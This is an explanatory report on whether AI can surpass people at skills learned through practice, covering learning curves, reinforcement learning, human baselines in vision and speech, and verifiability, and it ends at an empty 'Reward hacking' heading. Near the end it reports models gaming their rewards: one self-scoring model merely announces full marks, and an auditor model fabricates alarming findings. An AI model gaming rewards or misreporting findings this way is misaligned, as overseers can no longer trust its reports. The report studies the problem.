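# Whether AI will surpass people in skills learned through repetition, and which domains are most exposed

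## How people and machines learn from repeated attempts

People learn many skills by trying something, seeing how it went and trying again. After enough attempts, they can play a decent game of chess or find a tumour on a scan. Computer programs now learn some of the same skills in a similar way, and a program can make more attempts in a day than a person can in a lifetime. As of December 2026, programs have used practice to surpass the best people in several fields, starting with games, where attempts are quick, inexpensive and safe and a program can score each one. The dispute is about work where attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, or where nobody can tell soon afterwards whether an attempt went well.

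In this report, an attempt means one complete try at a task, from its starting point to a result. Playing a game of chess, reading one scan, returning one serve and debugging one program are all attempts. A person does each of these hundreds of times in similar form, and each try ends in something that could count as success or failure. Two kinds of ability fall outside the question. The first is making decisions that don't repeat. A board that decides whether to merge two companies can't try the same decision again, so it can't learn much from repetition. The second is knowledge that comes from being told. A nurse who is told the correct dose of a drug doesn't need to find it by trial and error. Most jobs combine repeated tasks, one-time decisions and knowledge learned from others.

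### How people improve with practice

Psychologists have measured practice for more than a century, mostly by timing it. Their best-known summary is the power law of practice:

T = a · N^(−b)

T is the time that one repetition takes, N is the number of repetitions so far, a is the time of the first one, and b sets how fast the time falls. Suppose a clerk needs 100 seconds to fill in an unfamiliar form, and b is 0.3. The tenth form takes 50 seconds, the hundredth 25 and the thousandth about 13. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, but each takes ten times as many forms as the last. The time falls by an average of about 5.5 seconds per form between the first and the tenth, but by only about a hundredth of a second per form between the hundredth and the thousandth.

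Hands and eyes also need some minimum time to do a real task, so researchers usually add a constant, c, to the formula. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* (2025) gives fitted values for a control group of young adults on a timed matrix task: a = 58.38, b = 0.78 and c = 42.41. With those values, the tenth repetition takes 52% of the time of the first, the twentieth takes 48%, and further practice would never bring it below 42%.

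The classic data on practice come from a cigar factory, where the psychologist Edward Crossman compared ten women who operated cigar-making machines and had very different amounts of experience (recounted in Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019, *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*). Production times were still falling very slightly even past ten million cigars. Crossman proposed that workers stumble on small variations of method by chance and keep the ones that save time. In his account, gains shrink because many variations are improvements at first, but fewer are as the method gets better. Rosenbaum and Janczyk simulated this kind of search with a program that drew random settings 2,000 times and kept a new one only if it beat the best so far. Over 2,000 runs, the improvements were concentrated at the start and became less frequent along the expected curve.

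It is less settled that the curve is a power law. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom found that a power law fitted the averaged data of 15 experiments better than its main rival, an exponential curve, in which each repetition removes a fixed share of the improvement still possible. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues explain why the average misleads. Late in practice only the slow learners are still improving, so a mixture of fast and slow exponential curves looks like a power law even if no learner follows one. In most of the experiments they reanalysed, an exponential curve with a slow start fitted best.

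Individual learning curves also have jumps. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, studied 25,280 curves from an online brain-training service, each with 500 scores. People improved smoothly within one strategy, with shrinking gains, then their scores often dipped briefly before they moved to a strategy that raised them further. This affects comparisons with machines, because a person who has levelled off may improve again after changing method. A measured human level applies only to the people tested, after the amount and kind of practice they had.

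Speed is not the goal of every skill. Rosenbaum and Janczyk point out that a violinist who has worked on a slow movement for years doesn't want to finish it sooner. But accuracy often levels off much as speed does. According to *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026), the share of correct responses to a given pitch in Chinese music classrooms rose from 0.656 on the first try to 0.704 on the fifth, and only to 0.727 on the thirtieth. Part of the late rise may merely reflect which pupils kept practising.

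*Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025) followed the same 14 trainee doctors as each read 200 prostate scans and saw the expert verdict after every one. The trainees' agreement with the experts rose by 24 to 30 percentage points over the first 50 scans and stopped rising after about 70 to 75. By the end, they agreed with the expert verdict about as well as two experts agreed with each other. The feedback may have limited them more than their eyesight did, since trainees who learn only from expert opinion can't find out when the experts are wrong.

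### Practice without feedback

Repetition alone does much less than repetition with feedback. In an experiment on judging visual motion, reported in *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence*, people who learned after each trial whether they had been right improved over the days of training, while people who practised without feedback hardly changed. In the 2023 study *Warning*, listeners who tried to tell fake speech from real did no better on the twentieth clip than on the first, though twenty clips is not much practice.

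*Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning* notes that some learners improve even without outside feedback when the task includes trials so easy that success is obvious to them. Even then, feedback can speed up learning considerably. Tennis players also get results without outside feedback, since they can see whether the ball lands in or out.

Much professional work lacks clear feedback. A doctor's wrong diagnosis may never be discovered, and when a patient sees many physicians, it may be that none of them learns the outcome. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* describes this problem at length. Years of experience can therefore include surprisingly few attempts with a known result. As one remedy, *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* proposes digital libraries of X-rays from patients with verified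 diagnoses, so that trainees can work through hundreds of cases and check each answer.

Learning also depends on how much information the feedback gives. In 1932 Trowbridge and Cason asked blindfolded people to draw a three-inch line. According to Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, some heard nothing about the result, some heard only whether the line was correct, and some heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch. The difference between hearing "wrong" and hearing "two eighths too long" also helps explain the methods for training machines.

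### Three ways to train a machine

Modern AI usually learns through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers, and training methods differ in where the examples come from and what the feedback contains.

The first method uses **labelled examples**. Developers collect inputs paired with the right answers, such as scans with biopsy results. The network produces an answer, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The quality of the labels largely limits how good the network can become. A network trained on radiologists' opinions will tend to reproduce them, including their mistakes, while one trained on biopsy results can learn to detect things the radiologists missed.

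**Imitation** works in the same way, except that the "right answer" is whatever a person did in a recorded example, such as the move a grandmaster played or the next word in a text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their general knowledge this way. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation can make a system competent at many tasks but probably cannot by itself take it past people in fields such as mathematics and science. Both have spent their careers on the alternative, learning by trial and error, so they can be expected to favor it. But their main argument is hard to dispute, because a record of what people did doesn't show how well an untried move would have worked. A system that imitates thousands of experts may still beat a typical expert, because it draws on more knowledge than any one person has and the experts'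 individual mistakes partly cancel out.

The alternative, **reinforcement learning**, is the closest to what people mean by practice. The system makes its own attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, describes it as trial and error with "only delayed evaluative feedback". The feedback is evaluative because the score measures how good an attempt was without showing what would have been better. It is also delayed, since the score may arrive long after the decision that led to it. For example, a chess program can lose on move 60 because of a mistake on move 20.

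### The loop, step by step

Take a computer program with a bug in it, and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is gone.

1. *Attempt.* The policy, which is the part of the system that chooses what to do, writes eight separate fixes. It chooses partly at random, so the fixes differ.
2. *Score.* The tests run on each fix. Two fixes pass and earn a reward of 1. Six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25.
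3. *Adjustment.* The training program compares each attempt with the average. The two successes stand at +0.75 and the six failures at −0.25. It then changes the parameters so that the choices in the successful fixes become slightly more probable and those in the failed fixes slightly less.

Then the changed policy tries again, on this bug or another one. In symbols, one common version of the adjustment for a single attempt is

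Δθ = η · (R − R̄) · ∇ log π(attempt)

Here θ stands for the parameters and Δθ for the change to them. R is the reward for this attempt, and R̄ is the average reward. π(attempt) is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt, and the last term of the formula is the direction of parameter change that increases the logarithm of this probability fastest. The step size η is small because one lucky success is weak evidence.

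If all eight fixes fail, every reward equals the average, R − R̄ is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the batch. Developers therefore often start with imitation and switch to reinforcement learning once the system succeeds occasionally. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, followed this order. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that can check every step of a proof.

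Not every task allows such a loop. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that how far an AI can "practice" a task depends on three conditions. It must be possible to start each attempt afresh, it must be practical to make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. Most paid work falls somewhere between chess, which meets all three conditions, and a murder trial, which meets none.

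The record up to the early 2020s fits this account well. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and the racing game Gran Turismo among the games in which reinforcement learning matched or exceeded human performance. They also concede that this success did not extend from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They expect measurements from the world, such as exam results or a patient's resting heart rate, to supply the rewards that open-ended problems lack. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether such signals are good enough, and this is one of the main disputes between them.

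### Where machine practice differs from human practice

The 14 trainees in the prostate study each had to read their own 200 scans, and what one learned from a difficult case could help the others only if that trainee could explain it. In machine learning, thousands of copies of one policy can make attempts at the same time. The training program combines their results into a single update, and every copy then runs with the improved parameters. The copies also don't tire or lose interest after thousands of scans. Hardware, electricity and the supply of tasks worth attempting limit how much they can practice.

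Machines usually need far more attempts than people do to reach the same skill, which researchers describe as lower sample efficiency. Part of this gap reflects what people have already learned, since a trainee doctor reads her first prostate scan after a medical education and more than twenty years of using her eyes. Even with a generous allowance for that experience, people still need far fewer attempts in many tasks. The difference matters a great deal when each attempt wears down a robot arm or takes up a patient's time, but little when attempts are nearly free.

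People also keep learning while they work. Silver and Sutton observed in 2025 that language models typically carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Such a system can make the same mistake every day until its developers retrain it, and then every copy stops making it at once.

### Tasks and occupations

Surpassing people at a task falls far short of replacing an occupation. A task is one kind of work with its own result, such as reading a prostate scan. An occupation is a set of tasks that a person is paid to do. Radiologists, for example, read many types of scan, advise on which scan to order, discuss findings with surgeons, guide needles during biopsies and take responsibility for the reports they sign.

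Of the 14 trainees, ten came from radiology and four were urologists in training with no experience of reading scans. Stegarescu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in spotting suspicious scans after 200 cases, though the comparison is rough with only four urologists. Even taken at face value, the result does not show that the four could work as radiologists.

The same caution applies to a machine that reads prostate scans better than any doctor. How much it changes the radiologist's job depends on how much of the working week that task fills, whether the other tasks can also be practised, and what hospitals, insurers and regulators allow. Researchers define an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do, and high exposure is not a forecast of job losses. Urologists increasingly read these scans too, so a machine that took over the reading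 would remove part of their job as well as the radiologist's.

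## Deciding what counts as surpassing people

Whether a machine reads prostate scans better than doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with, how performance is measured, and whether both worked under the same conditions. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. A system is superhuman if it beats the best available human baseline on a stated measure.

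### People, measures and conditions

Whether a model surpasses people can depend on which people it is compared with. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to work out whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. Local students got 80.8% right and paid online workers about 69%, so a language model that scored 75% would do better than the workers but worse than the students. Workers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the other workers.

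A firm that buys transcripts should compare software with the professionals it now pays. But a claim that machines have surpassed everyone should be tested against the best person available, who may be someone with unusual experience. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a test with short recordings of one Czech speaker whose speech is severely impaired. Strangers understood almost nothing. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged about 0.71 errors per character, and the best of them made 0.42, significantly fewer than a speech recogniser adapted to that speaker.

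Average accuracy is the usual measure, but it can hide rare, severe errors. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann found in *Too Good to Be True* (2026) that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating the same words. In the worst case it made more than 20 errors for every word spoken. Before averaging, they scored any such transcript as zero, the same as a blank page. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but less so for a user who has to rely on every transcript. Speed and cost are separate measures, and a machine that is slightly less accurate than a professional may still be the better buy.

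Whether AI surpasses people can depend as much on the conditions people are tested under as on which people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about pictures to people and to 20 AI models. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they answered 67% correctly, and 13 of the models did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they answered 81% correctly, and only 6 models did better.

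### Ratings for contests

In a two-player game nobody needs an answer key, because people and machines can play each other. Chess organisations turn the results into ratings with a formula named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 800 gives an expected score of about 0.99.

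An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who averages 0.76 per game over 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48. Ratings also become imprecise once a machine wins nearly every game. Changing one loss to a draw raises a score of 99 out of 100 to 99.5, which increases the estimated rating gap from about 800 points to about 920. A rating summarises play against ordinary opponents, so it can fail to reflect a weakness that only a deliberate search would find.

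### ImageNet and the 5% figure

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which a program had to name the object in a photo, choosing from 1,000 categories. The program made five guesses per photo and was counted as wrong only if none matched the label. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's network GoogLeNet won.

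*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports error rates for two people who labelled photos. One practised on 500 photos, then labelled 1,500 test photos and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photos. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. The 5.1% that the field adopted as the human error rate comes from the first person alone.

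In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the human figure of 5.1%. Over 1,500 photos, that difference comes to about two errors, and chance alone could move the human figure by about one percentage point in either direction. The paper cautions that the result doesn't show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

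Much of the human error came from too little practice with the categories. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 37% of the first annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as between more than 120 kinds of dog, and another 24% came from not realising that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet had trained on 1.2 million labelled photos. Small or thin objects caused 21% of its errors and none of the annotator's. An annotator who knew dogs well would presumably have made fewer mistakes, and a second opinion would also have helped. On the 204 photos that two people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%.

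The official labels were a bigger problem. While reviewing the mistakes, Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on only about 5 of the 1,500 photos, but later checks found far more problems. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), people chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photos. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the contest's 50,000 validation photos. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found several valid labels for a third of the photos. Allowing five guesses hides some of these faults, because a guesser can name several plausible labels.

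A faulty answer key can also favour systems that learned from the same kind of labels. When Volkov and colleagues rescored current models on a single guess, EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet labels, stayed at about 91%, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original labellers' habits.

The progress was still real. By 2020 the best models agreed with careful new labels better than the original labels did, as Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). But models did less well against people in a proper comparison. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on it for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), using five trained people and a new answer key that allowed several labels per photo. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of these people, five years after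 the first headline claiming superhuman performance. On the 590 categories of objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model.

Shankar and colleagues also used ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that some of them had collected earlier by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. On these photos, the human lead on objects grew to 10%. People did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. Part of the models' accuracy was therefore specific to the original test and didn't reflect general skill at recognizing images.

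By 2022 the best models reached about 97% on an answer key that allowed several labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed their remaining mistakes one by one. Nearly half were acceptable answers, but 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. So a system can beat people on average and still make mistakes that hardly any person would.

### The dispute over conversational speech

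Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the transcriber replaced with others, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. The standard test used two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, while CallHome is harder to follow because friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

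For years, researchers quoted a 4% human error rate for transcribing conversational speech, a figure that came from a "personal communication" with no data behind it. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a measurement. Microsoft, where the team worked, sent recordings to a transcription contractor every week, and one week the team added the test calls to the batch without comment. One worker transcribed each segment and another corrected it. Microsoft's software made very slightly fewer errors than the contractor, and the team announced that it had reached human parity.

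IBM doubted the figure used for human performance in transcribing telephone conversations. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the test and had a fourth check their work. They used the best of the three results as the human level.

| Word error rate, % | People, Switchboard | Software, Switchboard | People, CallHome | Software, CallHome |
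|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues (Microsoft) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| Saon and colleagues (IBM) | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 10.3 |

By IBM's measurement, the software was close to parity with people on Switchboard but far from it on CallHome. Saon and colleagues also pointed out that the software had been trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

Two of the Microsoft researchers answered both points in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). The software made more errors on the four speakers whose voices were new to it (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not trained on anyone's voice. The four were probably just harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to be sure. Stolcke and Droppo accepted that IBM had measured human error more thoroughly.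 They estimated that IBM's transcribers made a total of 12 to 18 listening passes, and noted that they heard whole conversations while Microsoft's contractor heard isolated segments. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still, and Stolcke and Droppo asked how much human effort the comparison should allow.

There is no single right place to draw the line. Microsoft measured ordinary professional work, which is what a buyer of transcripts gets, while IBM measured something closer to the human limit, so "parity" was a fair description of Microsoft's comparison but not of IBM's.

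A later correction of the reference transcripts strengthened the case that machines transcribe better than people. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the Switchboard reference by consulting human transcripts but no machine ones. Against the corrected reference, an IBM research system had an error rate of 2.3%. The two best human services, which charged $2.75 and $1.25 a minute, had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and Microsoft's commercial software had 4.5% at about 3 cents a minute. The IBM system received the calls already cut into utterances and had trained on most of the speakers, but its lead over ordinary professional work is still large. Faria and colleagues didn't compare it with a team that listens a dozen times.

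### Noisy and unfamiliar input in 2025 and 2026

People used to have their clearest advantage over speech recognisers on noisy recordings. In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, 20 people transcribed recordings with background noise and could replay them as often as they liked. They got 85.6% of the words right, and the best recogniser got 95.0%. On clean recordings the people had scored 95.1% and the same recogniser 97.0%, so noise lowered the people's score by almost ten points and the recogniser's by two.

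Speech recognisers still struggle in other conditions. When speakers overlap heavily, the word error rates of the seven systems in *MS-Bench* (2026) rise by 27 to 39 percentage points. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that in recordings of family life, the recogniser often transcribed only the louder of two speakers, while people usually transcribed both. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people did best overall on damaged emergency-radio audio, although a Whisper-based system beat them in some of the milder conditions.

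Some weaknesses belong to particular products and not to the technology. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven dictation systems. When one person read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom's system and one of OpenAI's had similar error rates, 7.4% and 7.3%. On the same person's whispered messages, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%. The systems also differed on a set with 107 speakers, where four left out 7 to 31% of whispered words and six left out under 2%. The fault can also lie outside the recogniser. When Mansoor and colleagues put a filter in front of Whisper to drop silent stretches of audio, its error rate on whispers rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

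Results in image recognition are similarly mixed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photos in six ways that were unlikely to appear in models' training data, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures. Nineteen students sorted the distorted photos into 16 categories, with 2.5 seconds to view each one. The best model was far ahead of the best student on three of the distortions and about level on the other three, though people beat every model on the most severe version of one. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because Li and colleagues took the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people for each condition. Still, people had won such tests easily a few years earlier.

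Whether AI surpasses people is less settled for tasks that go beyond naming an object. *GestaltBench* (2026) uses images in which the viewer has to join scattered cues into a whole. On the same 60 items, two people recognised 67% and three models recognised between 18% and 30%. Two people are a small sample, and stronger models may have been available, since GPT-5.5, the strongest one tested, already had successors. On one family of images in the larger test, the best model scored 88%, against a human average of 71%.

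### How good human baselines are

Most claims comparing AI with people rest on weaker baselines than these. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. About half reported no human result, and another 28% gave a human score without saying how many people were tested. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution.

These omissions can change whether a model appears to surpass people. One test, V*, asks about small details in large images, and its published human accuracy is 99%. Kang and colleagues measured 61% under the most favourable of their own conditions, but their participants couldn't zoom in, and some of the details were probably too small to see on the screen. A model that scored 80% would surpass people by the second figure but not by the first. Human accuracy also depends on the form of the answer, and fell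 by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues replaced a choice between two options with the tests' original lists.

Tests designed to be hard need particular care. Developers who build them from images that models got wrong also collect mislabeled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong, though part of that estimate depends on a single annotator.

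Better human baselines cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same computing budget, time and AI coding assistant, and the best human attempt at each task set the baseline. But some tasks had as few as two experts, so the best attempt may fall well short of what the best researcher in the field could do.

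Reporting standards can at least make weak baselines visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how the human test differed from the model's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

### A checklist for superhuman claims

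1. Who were the people? Look for their number, training and motivation, and for whether the claim concerns the average, a working professional or the best person.
2. What did the researchers measure? If they report only an average, ask for the worst failures, the time taken and the cost.
3. Did both sides have the same information, time, tools and answer format? If not, work out which side the difference helped.
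4. Who checked the answer key? A lead of one point means little if several per cent of the answers are wrong.
5. Is the lead larger than chance would produce, given the number of people as well as the number of test items?
6. Had the system seen the test items, or the same speakers or sources, in training? A fresh test set is the best check.
7. How many systems competed? The best of 50 models needs a comparison with the best of a good number of people.
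8. Does the lead survive the conditions of actual use, such as poor microphones, unusual images or people talking at once?

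## Checking whether each attempt can be scored

People who practise without feedback hardly improve, and a machine's training loop can't run at all without a score. The next step after deciding what counts as surpassing people at a skill is to find out whether anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Ideally, a program called an automatic check, or verifier, can do this without a person.

### Verifier's law

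The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the idea its best-known form in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

1. *Objective truth.* Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
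2. *Speed.* Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. *Scale.* Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. *Low noise.* The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. *Continuous reward.* The check can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

The table applies Wei's five properties to his examples of Sudoku, tested code, essays and diets. Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer.

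| | Sudoku | Program with unit tests | Essay | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes, for what the tests cover | For facts, but not for style | Mostly |
| Speed | Instant | Usually seconds | Minutes to hours | Years |
| Scale | Millions at once | Thousands at once | As many as there are readers | As many as there are volunteers |
| Low noise | Perfect | As good as the tests | Readers disagree | Many other things affect health |
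| Continuous reward | Poor | Share of tests passed | Rough grades | Yes, such as blood pressure |

Sudoku does badly only on the last property, because a grid with a few wrong digits may still need a complete rewrite. Wei points out that averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems still produces a graded score. The essay is harder to score, since checking every statement in it can take longer than writing it. The diet is the worst of the four, because eating only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

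Developers can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. A competition mathematics problem is hard to mark without an answer key, but once someone has written the key, a machine can easily use it to mark millions of attempts.

As evidence, Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) from the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would have struggled to become popular. These benchmarks therefore show that AI gets good at tasks that are easy to check, but they provide little evidence about other tasks. "Proportional" is also a figure of speech, because verifiability has no unit.

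Whether a task can be solved also matters a great deal. Checking a guess at a combination lock takes a second, but every wrong guess fails in the same way, so training has nothing to reinforce.

### When checking is as hard as doing

Checking an answer sometimes takes as much work as producing it. Wei's own example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as long to check as to work out. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) adds translation, where checking properly means translating the text again. It also describes searching a million PDF files for one number in a particular table of each. To check an answer, a person has to open the file and find the number.

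Sometimes checking an attempt is much harder than making it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors may take a very long time. Similarly, one working attack proves that a program is unsafe, but proving it safe means ruling out every possible attack, including those that use flaws the author hid on purpose.

A common reply is that whoever sets the task can demand evidence with the answer, such as the two primes or a formal proof, and send back anything too hard to check. This works well where such evidence exists, but a translator can't prove that a translation has the right tone.

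The objection limits the use of AI more than its training. A developer could pay people to look up the number in a thousand of the million PDF files and train a system on those. But checking each of the system's answers on the other 999,000 would cost the customer as much as doing the job by hand, so the customer has to rely on its average accuracy in a sample. That may be acceptable for market research, but it isn't for drug doses.

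### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth asked a similar question about people in *Educating Intuition* (2001). He called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was admired for predicting typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between and infected many of them. When they fell ill as he had predicted, their illness seemed to confirm his skill.

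Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied good intuition in people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that regularly predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

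Wei's five properties are all about feedback, so they cover only part of what Kahneman and Klein require. A forecast of next month's share prices can be scored very easily, though not until the month is over, because the prices will be public, exact and free to look up. But the available cues predict prices so weakly that a lot of practice brings little skill. Whether practice builds skill at a task therefore depends on how well the cues predict which attempts will be good, as well as on whether attempts can be scored.

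### Formulas and experienced judges

People can repeat a judgement for decades without getting better at it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether someone would succeed in training or return to crime. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

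Kahneman later described a typical study of this kind, in which 14 counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. The counsellors had each student's school grades, several aptitude tests, a four-page personal statement and a 45-minute interview. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

Grove, Zald and colleagues found the same pattern when they reviewed 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and the experts' level of experience made no clear difference. The experts were substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

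Unlike many experts, the formulas always gave the same answer for the same facts. They were also fitted to recorded outcomes that the experts had rarely seen together. A counsellor may never hear how most of her students did, but the university has all their grades. A profession in which people get too little feedback to learn much from experience may even be one where AI can easily surpass them, provided that somebody has recorded the outcomes.

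But records can also mislead a machine. The typhoid doctor's files would have shown excellent predictions, and a program trained on them would have learned to rely on his predictions. A bank knows who repaid a loan only among the people who got one, so its files contain no direct evidence about the applicants it turned down. Beating experts can also be a low bar, because where outcomes are hard to predict, a formula can do better than every expert and still be wrong much of the time.

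### Rubrics and AI judges

For softer work such as advice or writing, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose a patient writes that he has had chest pain for an hour. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for telling him not to drive and 3 for plain language, and take away 8 for suggesting that he wait. The score is

score = points earned / highest possible points

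An answer that mentions the ambulance in plain language but leaves out driving gets 13/18, or 72%. Also suggesting waiting a little first lowers the score to 5/18, or 28%. HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of health advice, has more than 48,000 such criteria, which 262 physicians helped produce. A language model checks whether each answer meets them.

A rubric divides one vague question into several easier ones, which makes the scores more consistent. But an answer that meets every criterion may still be dangerous in a way that nobody listed. The weights are also a matter of opinion. If they reward coverage, for instance, a system may learn to write long answers that mention everything.

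The model that applies the rubric also makes mistakes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that AI judges tended to favour longer answers and could be swayed by which answer came first. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but training rewards answers that exploit consistent ones. *LLM's Verification Problem* also questions how much a second model's approval adds if checking a translation is nearly as hard as translating.

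The clearest failures occur when a model marks its own work. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let the small model Qwen3.5-2B choose its own reward from 0 to 9. Even before training, 42 of the 71 ratings it gave as a single number were 9. After training, the model from one of the 60 runs gave answers in which it only announced a complete draft and full marks. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and few developers would train a model this way.

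In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) had trouble scoring a more realistic task. They trained Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to question other models and uncover hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, but the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and pick the stronger one. They also had to include models with nothing to hide, so that the auditor would be penalised for false alarms. With both changes, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

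### Reward hacking

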